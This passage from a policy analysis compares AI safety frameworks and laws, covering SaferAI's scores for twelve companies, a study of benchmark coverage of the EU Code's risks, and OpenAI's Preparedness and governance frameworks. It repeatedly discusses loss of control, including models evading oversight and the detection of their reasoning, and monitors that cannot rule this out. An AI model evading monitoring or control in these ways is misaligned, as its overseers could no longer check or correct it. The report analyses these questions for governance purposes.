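The open search is harder to check. A report of no new risks could mean that there were none or that nobody looked carefully. A regulator could ask for a record of who searched, which methods they used and why they rejected each candidate. Outsiders could criticise that record, though it would not prove the search was thorough.

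### What twelve company frameworks promise

To assess the twelve frameworks, researchers at SaferAI adapted 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scores 0 per cent on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100 per cent if it meets the highest standard. One researcher initially scored the criteria for identifying, analysing and treating risks, and another scored those for governance. Two more then checked all the scores for consistency.

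| What the framework should contain | Scores across the twelve companies |
|---|---|
| All 65 criteria, weighted | Median 18%; from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic) |
| A process for identifying unknown risks | Nine score 0%; the others score at most 10% |
| A defined level of acceptable risk | Highest 22% (Meta) |
| Security measures against theft or escape of a model | From 0% to 74% (Amazon) |
| Safeguards against misuse | From 10% to 40% |
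| Measures against loss of control | Median 6%; highest 30% (OpenAI) |

The near-zero scores on unknown risks are for open-ended testing, in which people probe a model without deciding beforehand what they expect to find. Amazon and G42 suggest that their testing might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA says it may test for "emerging risks", but none of the three describes a process designed to find such risks. A separate criterion covers identifying new areas of risk after release. Meta and Cohere both score 50 per cent on it, but most companies score poorly on both criteria.

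The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, made a stronger commitment by including a "dedicated workstream" for adding new categories of risk. The SaferAI researchers found no equivalent in the April 2025 version, so companies can evidently make such a commitment but have chosen not to.

Companies are harder to blame for low scores on loss of control, because the researchers wanted evidence that a model would be safe even if it were capable of escaping control, which nobody yet knows how to produce reliably. Google DeepMind says it is researching approaches, and OpenAI lists properties that a safe model should have. By contrast, Amazon can name the encryption standards it uses, because computer security is a much older field. A coder who recorded only that a framework "names loss of control" would still miss how little protection the company can offer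 against it.

These percentages measure how closely a policy's wording matches an ideal, so a score of 34 per cent doesn't mean that Anthropic controls a third of its risks. A company can do more or less than it publishes. For instance, xAI committed to sharing test results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. A company also earns points for having a threshold, even one set too high to catch anything. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third.

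The study also estimates that a framework combining the best existing commitment on each criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. This suggests that much of the shortfall comes from companies' choices, although keeping a commitment is harder than writing one.

### Public benchmarks and the risks in the EU Code

A duty to assess a risk achieves little without a suitable test. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) examined whether widely used public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) cover what the EU Code requires developers to assess. They chose six benchmarks with 194,955 questions in total, on subjects such as general knowledge, common sense and social bias. Five of the six appeared in the public documents of major developers.

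Experts labelled 597 questions with the capabilities and tendencies that the Code lists, such as offensive cyber skills and power-seeking. The researchers then compared three language models' labels with the experts' labels and used the model that agreed best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label the whole collection. Since the Code doesn't specify which capabilities contribute to which of its four named risks, the researchers had to decide that themselves.

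| Risk in the Code | Questions counted | Share of the collection | Questions on the most relevant capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
| CBRN | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 on CBRN capabilities |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 on offensive cyber capabilities |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | None on evading oversight, self-replication or automated AI research |

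The totals overstate coverage. Of the 844 questions counted under loss of control, 813 concern "misalignment with human intent", which leaves only 31 others. Most of the 813 test knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams. The total for manipulation is high mainly because it includes every question on which a wrong answer counts as a hallucination, and a question with two relevant labels is counted twice.

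The benchmarks contain no questions on evading oversight, which is not very surprising, since people wrote them to measure knowledge and bias. A multiple-choice question could hardly reveal whether a model would evade its supervisors. To test that, evaluators have to give the model tools, a task and some form of supervision to evade. Prandi and colleagues also left out specialist and confidential tests, such as those that METR runs, and a biosecurity benchmark that both OpenAI and Anthropic had used, so their study can't show that developers never test for these dangers. Their check against the experts is also weak evidence about rare subjects, since the 597 sampled questions probably included none on CBRN capabilities.

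Tests in which agents carry out tasks have since provided better evidence on control. They include the tests in which the UK AI Security Institute recorded unsanctioned actions and the shutdown checks in New South Wales's assessment framework. Both are important, but neither gives regulators a shared public test that every frontier developer must run. The finding by Prandi and colleagues still matters for anyone reading a company's results, because high scores on these six benchmarks are no evidence that a model will stay under control.

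### What OpenAI's 2025 policy commits it to do

A policy can call for a good test and still let the company skip the test. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) examines how firmly OpenAI's April 2025 policy committed the company to act. It uses affordance theory, which studies what an object enables people to do or prevents them from doing. In the theory's terms, a road sign "requests" that drivers stay out, while a locked barrier "demands" it.

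The researchers used three labels to describe OpenAI's policy. A "demand" is something nobody can work around, a "request" is something the policy calls for but people can avoid, and "allow" means the policy leaves the choice open. They found that the policy requests evaluation of three risks (biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and demands evaluation of none. Of the 24 subdomains in the MIT taxonomy, the policy requests some evaluation in three, requests some research in another three, including AI that pursues its own goals, and only allows evaluation in the remaining 18.

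The main reason is that OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decisions within management. That person appoints the members of the company's Safety Advisory Group, can reject its recommendations and decide without consulting it. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. The researchers add that the chief executive co-leads that committee, but they rely on a 2024 announcement of its formation, which may have been out of date.

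OpenAI also reserves the right to lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a highly dangerous system. It can do so only if it judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. These conditions limit the clause, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

Some of the study's conclusions are stronger than its evidence supports. A company can always ignore its own voluntary policy, so no such policy could "demand" anything under this definition, however firmly worded. Coggins and colleagues also conclude that OpenAI "encourages" the release of models with "medium" dangerous capabilities because it removed that level from its policy. Removing the level seems closer to allowing such releases than to encouraging them.

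The finding about who decides is more useful for comparing texts. A table of direct coverage would mark chemical weapons as covered both in a policy that lets the chief executive skip the test and in one that requires an outside body to approve the results. A column for who can waive the testing requirement would distinguish the two.

### How OpenAI maps its policy to law

OpenAI has designated its Frontier Governance Framework as the published framework that SB 53 requires it to follow. It also serves as the public summary of the framework that the EU Code requires. OpenAI (2026) says its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond what the law requires.

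If OpenAI made a promise only in the Preparedness Framework, California might be unable to penalise the company for breaking it, because OpenAI has designated a different document under SB 53. A court might disagree, particularly since OpenAI refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how it governs deployment.

OpenAI's governance framework defines loss of control using the Code's wording and two items from SB 53, evading control and autonomous acts that would be serious crimes. Its definition of cyber offence follows the Code and includes attacks that a person directs, which SB 53's definition excludes. A company subject to both laws may find it simplest to use the broader definition everywhere, in which case European wording could influence how it treats models in California.

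OpenAI's summary of California's threshold mentions more than 50 fatalities but not serious injuries, which the law also counts. OpenAI presents the fatalities as one example of severe harm, so it may not intend to exclude injuries.

The framework names four risks, but OpenAI's plans for them are at very different stages.

| Named risk | Levels of danger | What OpenAI says about its approach |
|---|---|---|
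| Cyber offence | Three tiers | Describes the thresholds as measurable |
| CBRN | Three tiers, defined mainly for biological and chemical threats | Still developing threat models for nuclear and radiological risks |
| Loss of control | Three tiers | Exploratory, except for AI self-improvement |
| Harmful manipulation | No tiers set out | Exploratory; favours monitoring after release |

A dataset would probably record direct coverage for every row. For nuclear weapons, OpenAI says that nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting, and that attackers face a major barrier in getting nuclear material and specialised equipment. These are reasonable grounds for concentrating on biology, but readers can't see that choice from the label "CBRN".

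A more basic problem with the tiers for loss of control is that the tests used to place a model become less trustworthy as it approaches the top tier. A model reaches the second tier if it can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluations, including monitoring of its written reasoning. It reaches the third if monitoring can't reliably rule out that it is evading human control. Treating a model as dangerous whenever testers can't rule out that it is, as OpenAI says it has done in some cases, would reduce this problem but not remove it.

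The EU Code's naming of harmful manipulation has so far had a clearer effect on OpenAI's framework than on its testing. OpenAI rated its o1 model "medium" for persuasion before releasing it, but in April 2025 it did not include persuasion among the three risks it prioritised for evaluation. The Code then named harmful manipulation, and OpenAI included it in the 2026 framework. The Code was probably an important reason, since OpenAI wrote the framework partly to comply with it.

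OpenAI describes the four risks on its list as those its framework "currently" addresses. It says it has structured processes for identifying risks, but gives few details of how they would identify a fifth. The version it supplies to the European AI Office may explain more, so the public summary may not be a complete account of what OpenAI does.

### What document comparisons cannot see

Unpublished national security rules, such as a requirement to run classified tests, are probably the most serious gap in a comparison of published texts on weapons and offensive cyber. Reviewers with security clearance could confirm whether such a rule exists and whom it binds without revealing its content. Until they do, the comparison can show which duties the public can read and invoke, but it can't rank governments by how well they protect people from these risks.

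Governments can also influence companies without issuing a rule. An official might ask a developer to delay a release, and the developer might agree because it wants government contracts or fears new legislation. The Japanese expert described this kind of pressure in saying that companies treat ministry guidance as an order. Researchers could find out whether it is common by interviewing several companies and officials, especially if they could match the interviews with dated changes in company policy. Without that evidence, comparing frameworks is a good way to learn what an authority can enforce, but it does not reliably predict what companies will do.

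Conversely, a strict duty may have little effect if nobody checks compliance. The EU AI Office began enforcement with a small evaluation unit, and the SaferAI researchers note that it is unclear what counts as a violation under California's law. Useful evidence would include how many models an authority has evaluated, how quickly it received the documents it requested and whether companies changed anything as a result. The number of fines would be harder to interpret, since zero could mean that every company complied or that no one investigated. Even without such figures, it is useful to know where companies have a duty that an authority can enforce, because extra staff can't make up for the lack of one.

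Texts also change after researchers have coded them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that by August OpenAI was revising the Preparedness Framework, which Coggins and colleagues had analysed. SaferAI scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026 with a version that no longer commits it to pause development unilaterally. Legislation can change just as quickly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* reports that a presidential order, a draft federal bill and an OpenAI proposal for a federal framework all appeared in early June 2026.

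A comparison of named risks can miss important changes even if researchers update it. Google DeepMind's earlier policy said that the company "will" update its safety case (the argument that a model is safe enough) through further testing and revised threat models. The next version said only that the company "may" do so if monitoring after release showed a need. Both versions would receive the same entry for direct coverage.

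Dated copies of each version and an explanation of every change would make such revisions easier to find, and researchers could then recode only the passages that had changed. OpenAI has promised to publish a changelog within 30 days of any material update to its governance framework. Without such records, an old comparison still shows what the texts contained on a particular date, but a company or legislator would have to check the current wording before relying on it.

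Even the current wording of a document may describe an aim. When OpenAI revised its Model Spec, a public account of how it wants its models to behave, in October 2026, it acknowledged that its current models did not yet fully reflect the document, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. The following month, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how the company contains models during research and monitors them after deployment. That account is closer to evidence of protection than a list of risks is, but it still comes from the company. An outside evaluator with access to the models and to records of failed safeguards could check its accuracy.
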